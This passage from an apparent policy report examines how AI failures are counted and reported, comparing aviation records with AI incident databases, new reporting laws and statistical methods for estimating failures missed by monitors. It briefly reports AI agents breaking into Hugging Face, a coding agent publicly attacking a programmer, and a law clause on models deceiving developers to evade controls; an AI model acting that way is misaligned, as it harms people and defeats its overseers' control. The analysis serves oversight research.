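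The trend does not rule out a smaller loss of reports. If 10% of shutdowns were missing throughout, the recorded rate would have fallen by the same proportion as the true one. A 10% error would not change the decision for a large fleet well inside its limit, but a single missing report could change it for a fleet with 250,000 engine-hours. The 1991 GAO audit does not show how many reports were missing either, because it examined Service Difficulty Reports, not the manufacturers' lists of shutdowns.

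The best way to find unreported shutdowns is to search the engine data that airplanes record in flight. Sampling a few flights would not work because shutdowns are so rare. At 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours, a 10% sample of a 250,000-hour record would contain half a shutdown on average. An auditor would need software to search every flight for an engine that stopped in the air, or could start with flights that diverted or were followed by an engine change. The full search is better because it also finds brief shutdowns. Neither the 1985 circular nor section 21.4 requires such a search, or an estimate of the share of shutdowns missing from the reports.

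## How AI failures get reported

When an airliner's engine stops in flight, the airline, the engine maker and the airplane maker may each have a record of it, but when a chatbot gives harmful advice, the company that runs it may hold the only record and may not know that the advice did any harm. The public usually learns of AI failures from news stories, so the best-known counts of AI failures are counts of news stories grouped into events.

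### Press reports and public databases

The AI Incident Database started with press reports because it had few other sources. Its *Initial Collection Methodology* explains that US airlines must report incidents to the FAA by law, while no such duty existed for AI. A research assistant used links that two researchers had collected to choose search terms, then read the promising results on the first three pages of Google. The page describes the collection as representing "public incidents", not everything that has gone wrong in the industry.

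Human editors now review submissions. They recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The annual number stayed below 100 until 2022.

The editors have since added entries faster. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 new entries from May to July 2026, numbered 1471 to 1618. Earlier roundups list 101 for August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025) and 108 for November to January (Atherton, 2026), and the numbering implies 109 for February to April. The twelve-month total of 466 can't be compared with the 362 for 2025, because it counts entries by the date the editors added them.

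The OECD's monitor uses software instead of editors to search news in several languages, group articles about the same event, and label each event an incident or, if no harm has occurred yet, a hazard. OECD's *AIM* (2025), a web page the organisation keeps updating, listed about 17,048 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026. The monthly total peaked at 435 in January 2026, according to Stanford HAI. The AI Incident Database logged fewer events in all of 2025.

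### Why the counts give no failure rate

Neither total can be turned into a failure rate, partly because what gets in depends on press coverage. The press reports a deepfake of a president but not a chatbot's wrong answer about a tax deadline. Stanford HAI notes that the AI Incident Database leans toward English-language media and high-visibility incidents. Georgetown's CSET adds in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* that such databases depend on volunteers, reports from citizens and irregular donations, so a count may also fall because a volunteer has less time.

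The record also depends on what interests its editors. At least 15 of the 148 entries from May to July 2026 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. After noticing reports of AI-generated videos around an election there, Atherton searched back through the local press. He warns against treating such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. His search probably made the record more complete for Kosovo, but it also made Kosovo look more troubled than countries where nobody had searched.

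Totals for past years also change because the editors keep adding old events. Of the first 122 entries in that batch, only 41 have incident dates within the three months, and a few go back to 2020 or 2021. TechRound reports that Cybernews, a news site, counted 346 incidents for 2025 in the same database where Stanford HAI counted 362.

Most incidents also appear in several stories. *From Incidents to Insights*, a 2025 analysis of the database, covered 962 incidents with 4,743 associated reports, so counting reports instead of incidents would give a total about five times too high. The database's editors group reports by hand. The OECD uses software, which can merge unrelated events or split one event into several entries. One of its September 2026 entries combines the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face with an unrelated copyright lawsuit. Two others, dated a day apart, both describe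 Anthropic stopping hostile groups from misusing Claude and may come from the same announcement.

Many entries are not failures in the engineering sense. Of the 16 most recent events on the OECD page in mid-September, eight were hazards, including a bank chief executive's warning about job losses and a debate over whether AI could make the price of Bitcoin crash. In the Cybernews count, 179 of the 346 incidents involved deepfakes, which provide little evidence about reliability when the generator has worked as designed.

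Even a complete list of incidents wouldn't give a failure rate without a measure of how much the systems were used. If people used AI systems twice as much in 2025 as in 2024, a 55% rise in incidents would mean a 22% fall in incidents per use. Nobody publishes total use across all the systems in the database, and it's hard to say what unit could count both robotaxi miles and forged videos.

The count may also have grown because harmful events got more attention. If 10,000 of them happened in each of the two years, and the press and the editors picked up 2.3% in the first year and 3.6% in the second, the recorded number would still rise from 233 to 362. The OECD checks for this roughly by comparing incidents with all AI news, and it reports that incidents' share has fallen. This is consistent with growing press interest in AI explaining part of the rise, but doesn't prove it, because the volume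 of AI news depends on product launches and share prices as well as on how much people use the products.

### Complaints and developers' own figures

Users see AI failures that never reach a newspaper, but they can report only those they notice, and they tend to report them to whoever sold them the product. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a European Commission poll in which consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% of the time and a government agency 10% of the time. If AI products follow the same pattern, an airline with a faulty chatbot will receive most of the complaints, the developer of the underlying model some, and regulators very few.

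Wei and Heim also found that some model developers have no channel for users to report harm, and that existing forms don't always ask what the harm was. Chinese rules have required providers to set up such channels since 2023. Many companies elsewhere collect bug reports and flagged answers, which McGregor (2026), the database's founder, calls "incident analogues" in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*. These would help count failures if companies published them with the number of conversations.

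Developers rarely describe individual incidents in public. The AI Incident Database set up a way to attach official responses from developers and deployers to its entries, following the practice in cybersecurity, but *From Incidents to Insights* found very few responses.

AI companies sometimes publish figures that a press database can't provide. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites two examples. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Anthropic analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found that fewer than 1 in 1,000 had severe potential for "disempowerment", which roughly means that the user was giving up their own judgement.

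Both figures have a denominator, which makes them closer to an engine shutdown rate than anything in the databases. But each company chose its own definition, so the two aren't comparable. Each figure also depends on how well the company's method identifies the relevant conversations, which outsiders can't check without the transcripts. Both are snapshots that the companies chose to release, whereas an engine maker has to report every month, whatever the rate.

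### Legal duties to report

By November 2025, only China, the EU, California and South Korea had adopted incident reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI, according to Wei and Heim (2026), the conference version of the same review. New York has since completed its own law, the RAISE Act. The table gives the main terms of the European and American reporting requirements.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Status in October 2026 |
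| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | Rules for high-risk systems postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | The same serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; the Code of Practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | In force since August 2025; signing the Code is voluntary |
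| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" involving frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in an emergency | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incidents involving frontier models | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

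The postponement comes from the EU's "omnibus" amendments, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duty to report serious incidents with high-risk systems will probably have little effect until the rules that define those systems apply. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the New York date. Under an earlier version of the act, reports would have gone to the state's Attorney General.

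All these deadlines start when the company learns of the incident or connects it to its system. A company that notices late can therefore still comply in full, and the nine days OpenAI took to link its agents to Hugging Face would not have counted against a deadline. The EU Act lets companies file an incomplete first report and add the details later, which helps failures get counted. For the same reason, the FAA forbids airlines to hold back a Service Difficulty Report until they have every detail.

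A federal bill, H.R. 9333, appeared in June 2026. According to McGregor, it would define the many terms in use, from "failure mode" to "catastrophe", and create a path toward national reporting, starting with voluntary measures.

### A test with ten incidents

A reporting law with a short deadline can still miss most of the important incidents if its trigger is badly chosen. Gomez and colleagues, most of them at the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, tried to find out what kinds of incident a set of triggers would miss. They drew up a framework from AI laws and from reporting rules in public health, finance, cybersecurity and nuclear safety, and worked through ten incidents to see how it would handle each one.

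The framework is a flowchart with eight criteria. An assessor first asks whether AI was a cause (1) and whether existing law excludes the subject, as it often does for military uses (2). An event goes straight to the highest level if it involves help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or the developer losing control of the model (3). The assessor then checks whether to group the event with earlier ones that share its root cause (4), and scores the kind and severity of harm from 1 to 5 (5). Finally, the assessor checks whether the incident is spreading across borders (6), has done irreversible damage that affects other countries (7), or was a near miss that exposes a weakness elsewhere (8).

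There are three possible outcomes. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate a response, "alert" means they should share information, and "discard" means no international response is necessary.

| Incident | Outcome | Difficulty or deciding point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State-sponsored hackers used Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | Met the conditions for immediate escalation |
| Users made sexualised deepfakes with Grok | Escalate | Each image scored too low alone |
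| Researchers reached an exposed database of an AI agent platform | Alert | Little actual harm, but a strong near miss |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | No single event to assess |
| Coding agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert | Nobody identified the operator or the model |
| Alleged plot to use ricin, a poison, in India | Discard | AI involvement unconfirmed |
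| Israeli military reportedly used AI to choose targets | Discard | Military use outside scope |
| OpenAI allegedly did not alert police to a user who later shot people at a school | Discard | AI did not cause the attack |
| Russian military intelligence funded AI-made fake news | Escalate | Assessed as a cluster across borders |
| Russian-linked websites planted propaganda in chatbots' training data | Escalate | Assessed as a cluster across borders |

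Of the five incidents that were escalated, two produced an alert and three were discarded. The framework worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI had a clear role. Two incidents were discarded over whether AI had caused them, and the third because military uses were excluded. In the ricin case, investigators had not established whether AI was involved. An aviation regulator would normally keep a doubtful event on the list until someone had explained it. In the school shooting case, OpenAI's systems had reportedly flagged the conversations and the company did not pass them on. AI didn't cause that attack, but the case would belong in any study of how often companies report the dangers they detect.

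The results for deepfakes and psychological harm are less solid than they look in the table. Gomez and colleagues write that both incidents escalated on severity once the assessors had grouped the individual cases. Escalation on severity requires at least Level 4. But they also write that neither incident reached Level 4 in any single category of harm, only Level 3 in several, and that the scale has no way to combine categories. These statements are hard to reconcile, so the escalations seem to rest partly on judgement. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently.

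The test can't show what share of real incidents the framework would catch. Gomez and colleagues chose the ten cases to cover different kinds of risk, and nearly all were already public. The test could not have included an incident that the developer never noticed, or noticed but didn't disclose. The last two cases also include the same entry in the AI Incident Database.

### What the laws would miss

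Gomez and colleagues checked the EU AI Act and SB 53, as they stood in April 2026, for the weaknesses that the exercise with the ten incidents had exposed. They did not apply either law to the incidents.

They found that both laws mostly require reports only after harm has occurred. As they read SB 53, the theft of a model's weights becomes reportable only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The developer would know about the theft at once but might never hear about the injury, which could happen months later in another country. The only exception they found in SB 53 is for a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. International health rules, by contrast, require a country to report even a single case of smallpox immediately.

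The laws also assess incidents one at a time. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour without the subjects' consent. Each image might score 2 or 3 for severity, so a rule that assesses them separately could leave out all of them. EU financial rules require banks to combine computer failures that share a root cause, and AI laws could do the same.

Reporting thresholds can be too vague or too high. The EU Act covers breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, but a developer would have to work out what each law requires and what a breach would look like in its logs. SB 53 uses numbers, including death or serious injury to more than 50 people and damage of more than $1 billion. These are clear, but a data breach that caused documented distress to 10,000 people would meet neither. The EU's financial rules also use numbers but set lower thresholds, such as 100,000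 affected clients or a failure lasting more than 24 hours.

The hardest failures to report are those with no beginning or end. If hundreds of thousands of chatbot users are in distress every week, a reporting rule triggered by individual events would apply either constantly or never. Gomez and colleagues propose borrowing from banks, which compare fraud losses with a normal level and act when the losses exceed a set tolerance. A developer would likewise report an abnormal change in the rate of distress.

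Reports of AI failures need an exposure figure as well as a count. If 0.07% of 700 million weekly users show signs of distress, that is 490,000 people. If the number later rises to 560,000, the rate may have gone up to 0.08%, which might exceed a tolerance, or the service may have grown to 800 million users with no change in the rate. Companies would also have to agree on definitions first. Otherwise, each would set its own baseline, and a company with a high failure rate from the start would look stable.

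### Lessons from nine industries

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting systems in nine US industries, including nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, medicines, rail and healthcare. The comparison covered seven points: the system's purpose, who reports to whom, the type of incident, how close it came to harm, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters are anonymous, and what happens afterward.

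Wei and Heim found that the purpose of a reporting system affects most of the other choices in its design. A system meant for learning works better if reporters don't have to fear punishment, while one meant to hold companies responsible needs names and penalties. Few systems manage both, so Wei and Heim suggest running separate ones. US aviation does this, with mandatory reports to the FAA and a confidential reporting system at NASA.

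NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation has received more than two million reports since 1975, and AI policy writers often propose copying it. NASA also runs a version for railroads, but only 23 of about 800 US railroad companies joined. AI may resemble rail more than aviation here, because AI developers compete fiercely, have been reluctant to share technical information, and have almost no labor unions to help run a reporting program for employees.

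Collecting reports from several groups can make a record more complete. One study estimated that the FAA's systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. FAA air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that others had also filed. Hospitals, banks, courts and companies that build products on other companies' models could similarly report AI failures.

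Compulsory reporting can work, but companies use gaps in the rules. Some US states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws, and companies then did not report thefts in which the hackers had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumers' complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Under vague federal rules on defects, car makers denied that problems with their cars were safety-related, and one later recalled its cars for the same problems. AI companies could similarly argue over whether a wrong answer was a "serious" incident.

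### Would the reports pass an aviation audit?

An auditor of engine shutdowns can match lists from different companies, use a common definition, divide the count by engine-hours and check other records for missing events. The table applies the same tests to AI.

| Route | Independent second source | Common list of events | Exposure figure | Someone who checks completeness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
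| AI Incident Database | Other news reports, sometimes of the same original story | Broad definition that editors apply | None | No |
| OECD monitor | Other news reports | OECD definitions that software applies | Only the share of AI news | No |
| User complaints | The company's logs | Each company has its own | Known to the company | Only the company |
| Developers' own studies | Rarely any | Each company has its own | Yes | Only the company |
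| EU AI Act | Possibly reports from other companies in the supply chain | Yes, but partly vague | Not required | Regulators can investigate, but need a reason to look |
| California's SB 53 | Hotline for the public | Yes, but narrow | Not required | No routine check |

The laws are strongest on common definitions and weakest on exposure, meaning how much people use a product. Exposure is the easiest data for companies to supply because their computers already log every conversation. Without it, a regulator that receives five reports from a company can't tell whether that is many or few. The regulator also can't tell whether a company that reports nothing has a safe product or poor monitoring. The FAA had the same difficulty with airlines that reported almost no shutdowns.

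Once New York's law takes effect, the biggest developers will have to report some of the same incidents to authorities in California, New York and Brussels. The three authorities could compare their lists and ask about any incident that appears on only one. But an incident that the developer missed or misclassified would probably be absent from all three, because the same company files every report. Better evidence of these incidents would come from outside the developer, such as a hospital's record of a patient harmed by a chatbot's advice or a security report from a company that an AI agent attacked.

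Gomez and colleagues explain why such outside evidence is hard to use. The developer sees the dangerous conversation but not the injury, while a doctor or police officer may see the injury without knowing about the conversation. The developer also has the least reason to report. They see this as an argument for compulsory reporting, though a duty to report would help only with what the developer has noticed, and someone would still have to link the conversation to the injury.

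### The case against broad mandatory reporting

Companies' biggest objection to reporting failures is probably the risk of lawsuits, since a careful account of how a product hurt someone would help a plaintiff's lawyer. McGregor points to a March 2026 verdict in which a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, with about two thousand similar suits pending. He thinks this risk largely explains why companies haven't contributed to a shared record in the eight years since he began the database. Wei and Heim note that companies afraid of litigation may deliberately keep fewer documents, so a badly designed reporting duty could leave investigators with fewer records.

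The usual way to encourage reporting is to keep the reports out of court. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. But an injured person may then lose the best evidence of what happened. A compromise would protect the report but let courts demand the underlying logs. McGregor suggests that in-house lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without creating new liabilities. That could make products safer, but outsiders would not learn how many failures occurred.

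Trade secrets are a weaker objection to counting AI failures than to investigating them. Outsiders investigating why a model failed may need details of its training data and design, which developers guard closely. Counts of failures and conversations don't reveal those details, but they do reveal how much business a company has, so a regulator might have to keep the conversation counts confidential and publish only the failure rates. Aircraft engine makers compete too, and they report their engines' shutdowns and engine-hours to the FAA every month.

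Privacy is a harder problem, because the evidence of a chatbot's failure is often a conversation about someone's illness, marriage or debts. Most reports could leave out the conversation and give only the type of failure, the date and the system version. An auditor checking the classification would still have to read some transcripts, under strict rules. If customers have arranged for the company not to keep conversations, there may be no transcripts to check.

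The last objection is that a broad duty to report would overwhelm regulators with trivial reports. Wei and Heim agree that reporting thresholds can be too low, and they cite an estimate from healthcare that near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harmful events. At that rate, a company with 20 harmful events a year might have to file 6,000 more reports. The FAA gave a similar reason when it withdrew its broader rule for Service Difficulty Reports.

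Regulators could avoid most of that burden by asking for full reports only on severe incidents and monthly totals for everything else, along with how much the system was used. Twelve lines a year would cover the 6,000 near misses. Totals are harder to check than individual reports, so the company would have to keep the underlying list for an auditor to sample. It would also need an agreed definition of a near miss, which doesn't yet exist for AI.

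McGregor recommends that governments start with security incidents, such as attacks on AI systems, because they already have ways to collect reports of software vulnerabilities and companies object less. This is a realistic first step that would build up staff and procedures. But most failures that make an AI system unreliable, such as invented refund rules and wrong drug doses, involve no attacker, so a security register would leave them out.

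## Estimating how many failures are missing

New reporting laws will give regulators longer lists of AI failures, but regulators also need to know what share of the real failures a list contains. They can estimate how many are missing by comparing the list with a second one, or by having someone search for failures among the cases that nobody reported.

### Comparing two lists

When two people proofread the same page separately, the less their findings overlap, the more mistakes both have probably missed. Statisticians use this overlap to estimate the number missed, with a method called capture-recapture that biologists use to count animals. A biologist nets some fish, marks them, puts them back and later nets some more. The smaller the share of marked fish in the second catch, the higher the estimate of how many fish are in the lake.

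Suppose an airline has a list of 60 engine failures, a repair shop has a list of 50, and 40 failures are on both. The airline's list contains 40 of the shop's 50 failures, or 80%. If the shop's failures are typical, the airline recorded about 80% of all failures, so there were about 60 / 0.8 = 75. With n₁ and n₂ for the lengths of the lists, m for the overlap and N for the real total, the calculation is:

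m / n₂ = n₁ / N, so N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 60 × 50 / 40 = 75

The two lists together contain 60 + 50 − 40 = 70 of the estimated 75 failures, so about five are missing from both and the merged list is about 93% complete.

Because of chance, the total could reasonably be anywhere from 70 to about 81. The range gets much wider when the overlap is small. Lists of 12 and 10 that share two failures imply a total of 60, but three shared failures would imply 40 and one would imply 120. *Context Engineering* (2026), a practitioner's paper that applies the method to reviews of AI-assisted work, has a case with no overlap, where the formula divides by zero.

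Matching errors also affect the estimate. If an auditor compares the lists event by event, as with engine shutdowns, and misses five of the 40 shared failures because the dates differ, she will estimate 86 failures instead of 75.

### Why the estimate is often too low

The formula assumes that a failure on one list is no more likely than any other failure to be on the other list. Severe failures usually break this assumption. An engine fire will be on every list, while a brief stall may be on none. In the invented example below, each list includes 80% of severe failures and 20% of minor ones.

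| Failures | Real number | On list A | On list B | On both | Estimated total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severe | 50 | 40 | 40 | 32 | 50 |
| Minor | 100 | 20 | 20 | 4 | 100 |
| All, without separating them | 150 | 60 | 60 | 36 | 100 |

An analyst who ignores severity estimates 100 failures when there were 150. The two lists together contain 84, so she thinks they are 84% complete, but the real figure is 56%. Most of the failures that appear on both lists are severe, which makes the lists look more complete than they are. If she estimates each severity group separately and adds the results, she gets the right total.

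Separating the groups works perfectly here only because all the failures within a group are equally easy to find. Real failures vary in many ways that an analyst can't see. Separating groups also can't reveal failures that had no chance of getting on either list, such as wrong answers that everyone believed.

The estimate can also be too high. A pilot who has told NASA about a mistake may feel no need to tell the airline as well, which makes the overlap between NASA's reports and the airline's too small.

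The overlap between the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor would be a poor basis for estimating how many AI incidents are missing. Both draw on news reports, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), so they are likely to share widely covered incidents and both miss any that no journalist heard about. At best, their overlap could be used to estimate how many incidents reached the press. Public sources also overrepresent serious incidents. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a study of AI failures that give no warning, rates 83% of its incidents as high or critical severity, partly because minor ones rarely reach court documents or regulatory filings.

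Two reviewers who read the same conversations give a better comparison. In *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), two annotators separately labeled 80 test conversations with an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. The first found defects in 15 conversations and the second in nine, with eight in common. The formula gives 15 × 9 / 8, or about 17 defective conversations, and the annotators had found 16 of them. By this estimate, the first annotator caught about 89% of the defective conversations and the second about 53%.

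Zhang and colleagues did not make this calculation, but they examined the eight disagreements and concluded that seven were real defects that one annotator had missed. Dropping the eighth lowers the estimate to 15 or 16, depending on which annotator flagged it. Even 17 is probably too low, since both annotators will have found the obvious defects and may have missed the same subtle ones.

With only one list, an analyst can still estimate how often users will meet a defect that nobody has recorded. If 200 encounters with defects include 12 defects that appear only once, the chance that the next encounter involves a new defect is about 12 / 200, or 6%. *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) tests this estimate on synthetic data, where the true answer is known. With 25 encounters, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true value averaged 27.7%. The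 average estimate was not too low at any sample size tested. But the calculation assumes a record of every encounter, and real bug archives contain only the reported ones.

### Auditing a random sample

Severe failures no longer distort the estimate if one of the lists comes from a random sample that reviewers check thoroughly, because random selection doesn't favor severe cases. A hospital could have doctors read 500 patient charts chosen at random. If they find 40 injuries from treatment and staff had reported 8 of them, the reporting system captures about 20% of such injuries.

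An AI company can use the same approach to estimate how many failures its monitor misses. Suppose the monitor flags 10,000 of a million conversations, and reviewers confirm 4,000 of these as failures. The reviewers then read a random 2,000 of the 990,000 unflagged conversations and find six failures.

Missed failures ≈ 990,000 × 6 / 2,000 = 2,970

Recall ≈ 4,000 / (4,000 + 2,970) = 57%

About 43% of the company's failures were not flagged. The audit took a fifth as much reading as the flags did.

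Six is a small count, however, and another sample of the same size might easily have contained three failures or ten. A standard 95% interval for the number missed runs from about 1,100 to 6,500, which puts recall between 38% and 79%. If the reviewers read 8,000 conversations and found 24 failures, the central estimate would be the same, but the interval for recall would narrow to between 48% and 68%.

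When a random sample of n cases contains no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 / n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If a sample of 2,000 unflagged conversations contains no failures, the limit is 0.15%, or about 1,500 missed failures among all the unflagged conversations. The monitor could therefore still be missing about a quarter of all failures.

Reviewers may also miss failures. If they miss the same share in flagged and unflagged conversations, their estimate of the monitor's recall will be about right, but their estimate of total failures will be too low. However, unflagged failures are likely to be subtler and harder for reviewers to notice. In that case, the audit will overestimate the monitor's recall.

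### Making audits cheaper

Reviewers spend most of a random audit reading conversations where nothing went wrong. They can save time by reading a larger share of the suspicious ones, as long as they correct for it afterward. Suppose a company divides its unflagged conversations into 90,000 that look slightly suspicious and 900,000 that don't, and reads 1,000 from each group. To estimate the total number of failures, it counts each failure found in the suspicious group as 90 and each one found in the other group as 900.

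Pinterest uses a version of this method to measure how often its users see posts that break its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has run daily for over a year. Posts are more likely to be selected if many people viewed them or if the company's safety models rate them as risky, and the result is weighted to correct for these unequal chances. An AI model then labels the sampled posts using instructions that experts have reviewed. For the same number of labels, samples chosen using the risk ratings contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples chosen without them.

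Sampling suspicious posts too heavily makes the estimate less certain. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, moderate oversampling narrowed the uncertainty by about 46%, but extreme oversampling left it almost three times as wide as moderate oversampling did. When oversampling is extreme, a rare violation among apparently harmless posts represents so many other posts that it can dominate the result.

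Across Pinterest's policies, the measured share of views that went to violating content correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. Harmful content can therefore increase without a matching increase in complaints. Pinterest keeps the actual levels confidential, so outsiders can't calculate what share of violations its users report. Its system measures what people post rather than AI failures, but a chatbot company could sample conversations the same way.

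### An audit of a mental-health chatbot

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited Ash, a deployed AI chatbot for mental health. Ash should offer crisis resources, such as a hotline number, when a user may be at risk of suicide or self-harm. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

A study of the chatbot Ash sampled 20,000 random conversations from September and December 2025, all with users who had agreed to share their data for research. An AI judge flagged 800 for possible suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Ash's safety classifier, which shows users a banner with crisis resources, had detected 456 of these. Psychologists read the other 344 and confirmed a risk in 80. The chatbot had offered crisis resources in 77 of those 80, which left three failures, all involving self-harm.

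This part of the audit covered only conversations that the judge had flagged, so Stamatis and colleagues also gave clinicians a random sample of 600 of the 20,000 conversations, without telling them what the judge or the classifier had found. The clinicians confirmed a risk in six. The judge had flagged all six, and the chatbot had offered crisis resources in each.

The judge's measured recall is 100%, but with so few cases the confidence interval runs from 54% to 100%. By the rule of three, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.5% of conversations, which would mean 100 failures in the 20,000 conversations, compared with the three that the audit found. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that a sample this size can't detect rare kinds of failure. Only about 1% of conversations involved a risk, so clinicians would have to read roughly 10,000 to test the judge on 100 that did.

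The audit's design is still much better than counting complaints, because someone looked for failures where the software had found none. The result may not hold for users who refused to share their data, because they could differ in how distressed they are or how much they trust the product.

### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

In September, clinicians read conversations that the judge had flagged in at least one of four runs. This produced more false alarms than they had time to review, so in December they read only those flagged in at least three. A company with millions of conversations may not be able to check any of its flags, but it can still estimate the share of conversations with failures if it knows how often its detector makes mistakes.

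Besides recall, the company needs the false-positive rate, which is the share of good conversations that the detector wrongly flags. The flagged share is made up of real failures that the detector catches and good conversations that it flags by mistake:

flagged share = recall × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

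Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for AI models that grade other models' answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes publishing the corrected result with a confidence interval.

The estimate is very sensitive to the detector's false-positive rate when failures are rare. The table assumes that a detector with 60% recall flags 1% of conversations.

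| False-positive rate | Estimated true share of failures |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.67% |
| 0.5% | 0.84% |
| 0.9% | 0.17% |
| 1.0% | 0% |
| 1.2% | Negative, so impossible |

Raising the assumed false-positive rate from 0.5% to 0.9% cuts the estimated failure rate by 80%, but a company would need a large test to tell these two false-positive rates apart. Suppose reviewers check the detector on 1,000 good conversations and it wrongly flags five. The measured false-positive rate is 0.5%, but the real one could be from about 0.2% to 1.2%, so the true failure rate could be from zero to about 1.4%. If the detector wrongly flags 100 of 20,000 good conversations, the range for the true failure rate narrows to roughly 0.7% to 1.0%.

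In a similar example with even rarer events, Dobi and colleagues note that if 0.1% of views go to violating posts and the labeler wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its detections are false. They recommend correcting the measured prevalence once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of it. Pinterest also tunes its labeling instructions mainly to reduce false positives, while limiting the loss of recall.

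The formula gives a negative estimate when the measured rate is below the false-positive rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies it to GPT-5.4's judgements of whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched three of 94 different ones, a false-positive rate of 3.2%. When the model matched less than 3.2% of pairs in a larger set, the researchers set the estimate to zero, which doesn't prove that the set contained no similar pairs.

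The correction also fails if a detector can barely tell failures from good conversations. Suppose it flags 2% of failures and 0.9% of good conversations. If it flags 1.0% of all conversations, the formula gives a failure rate of 9%, and if it flags 1.1%, the formula gives 18%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the uncertainty can grow sharply in such cases. It also considers a method that starts with the failure rate in a human-labeled sample, then adjusts it according to whether the AI judge flags a larger share of the full set than of that sample.

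A corrected failure rate can change much faster than the number of flags. In the audited million conversations, the monitor wrongly flagged 6,000 of about 993,000 good ones, or 0.6%, and its recall was 57%. If it flags 12,000 of a million conversations the next month, the formula gives an estimate of about 10,500 failures, up from 6,970. Flags rise by 20% but estimated failures rise by about 50%, because the number of false alarms hardly changes.

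This assumes that the monitor makes mistakes as often as it did in the audit. A new version of the chatbot might fail in ways the monitor doesn't detect, and the company would see fewer flags and conclude that the product had improved. Dobi and colleagues send a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers to keep measuring the labeler's accuracy on current content.

### When a detector flags nothing

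Zhang and colleagues found the worst case for the correction in the ordering agent for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automated check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. When the flagged share is zero, the formula gives a true share of zero or less, whatever the check's recall. People had to read the conversations to find out how many defects the check had missed.

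The AI judge had recorded many of the problems. It wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. But it scored only intent, brand voice and personalization, so it filed nearly all its notes about faulty orders and confirmations under brand voice. The pass/fail check didn't use those scores. It failed a conversation only for technical faults, such as the agent not responding, or for breaking a fixed rule.

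In an earlier batch, the system caught two of the nine recurring problems that people found, so its recall was probably low even when it worked. The exact figures may not apply to ordinary customers, because a program generated the conversations and deliberately included many complicated orders, which are hard for the judge to assess.

### Wildlife strikes

Aviation has one of the clearer examples of a measured reporting rate. The FAA keeps a database of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, built mostly from voluntary reports by pilots, airports, mechanics and others. It received 22,372 reports in 2024, according to the FAA's *No Fowl Play*. A study in the mid-1990s showed the FAA that only some strikes were being reported.

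*Trends in Wildlife Strike Reporting* (Dolbeer, 2009) examined whether voluntary reporting, which is still the system today, gave the FAA enough data or whether reporting should be mandatory. In a later study for the agency, Dolbeer estimated that the database contained 47% of the strikes from 2009 to 2013, up from 42% for 2004 to 2008 (General Aviation News, *Wildlife strike reporting on the rise*, 2015). If the number of strikes stayed the same, that change would increase the number of reports by 12%.

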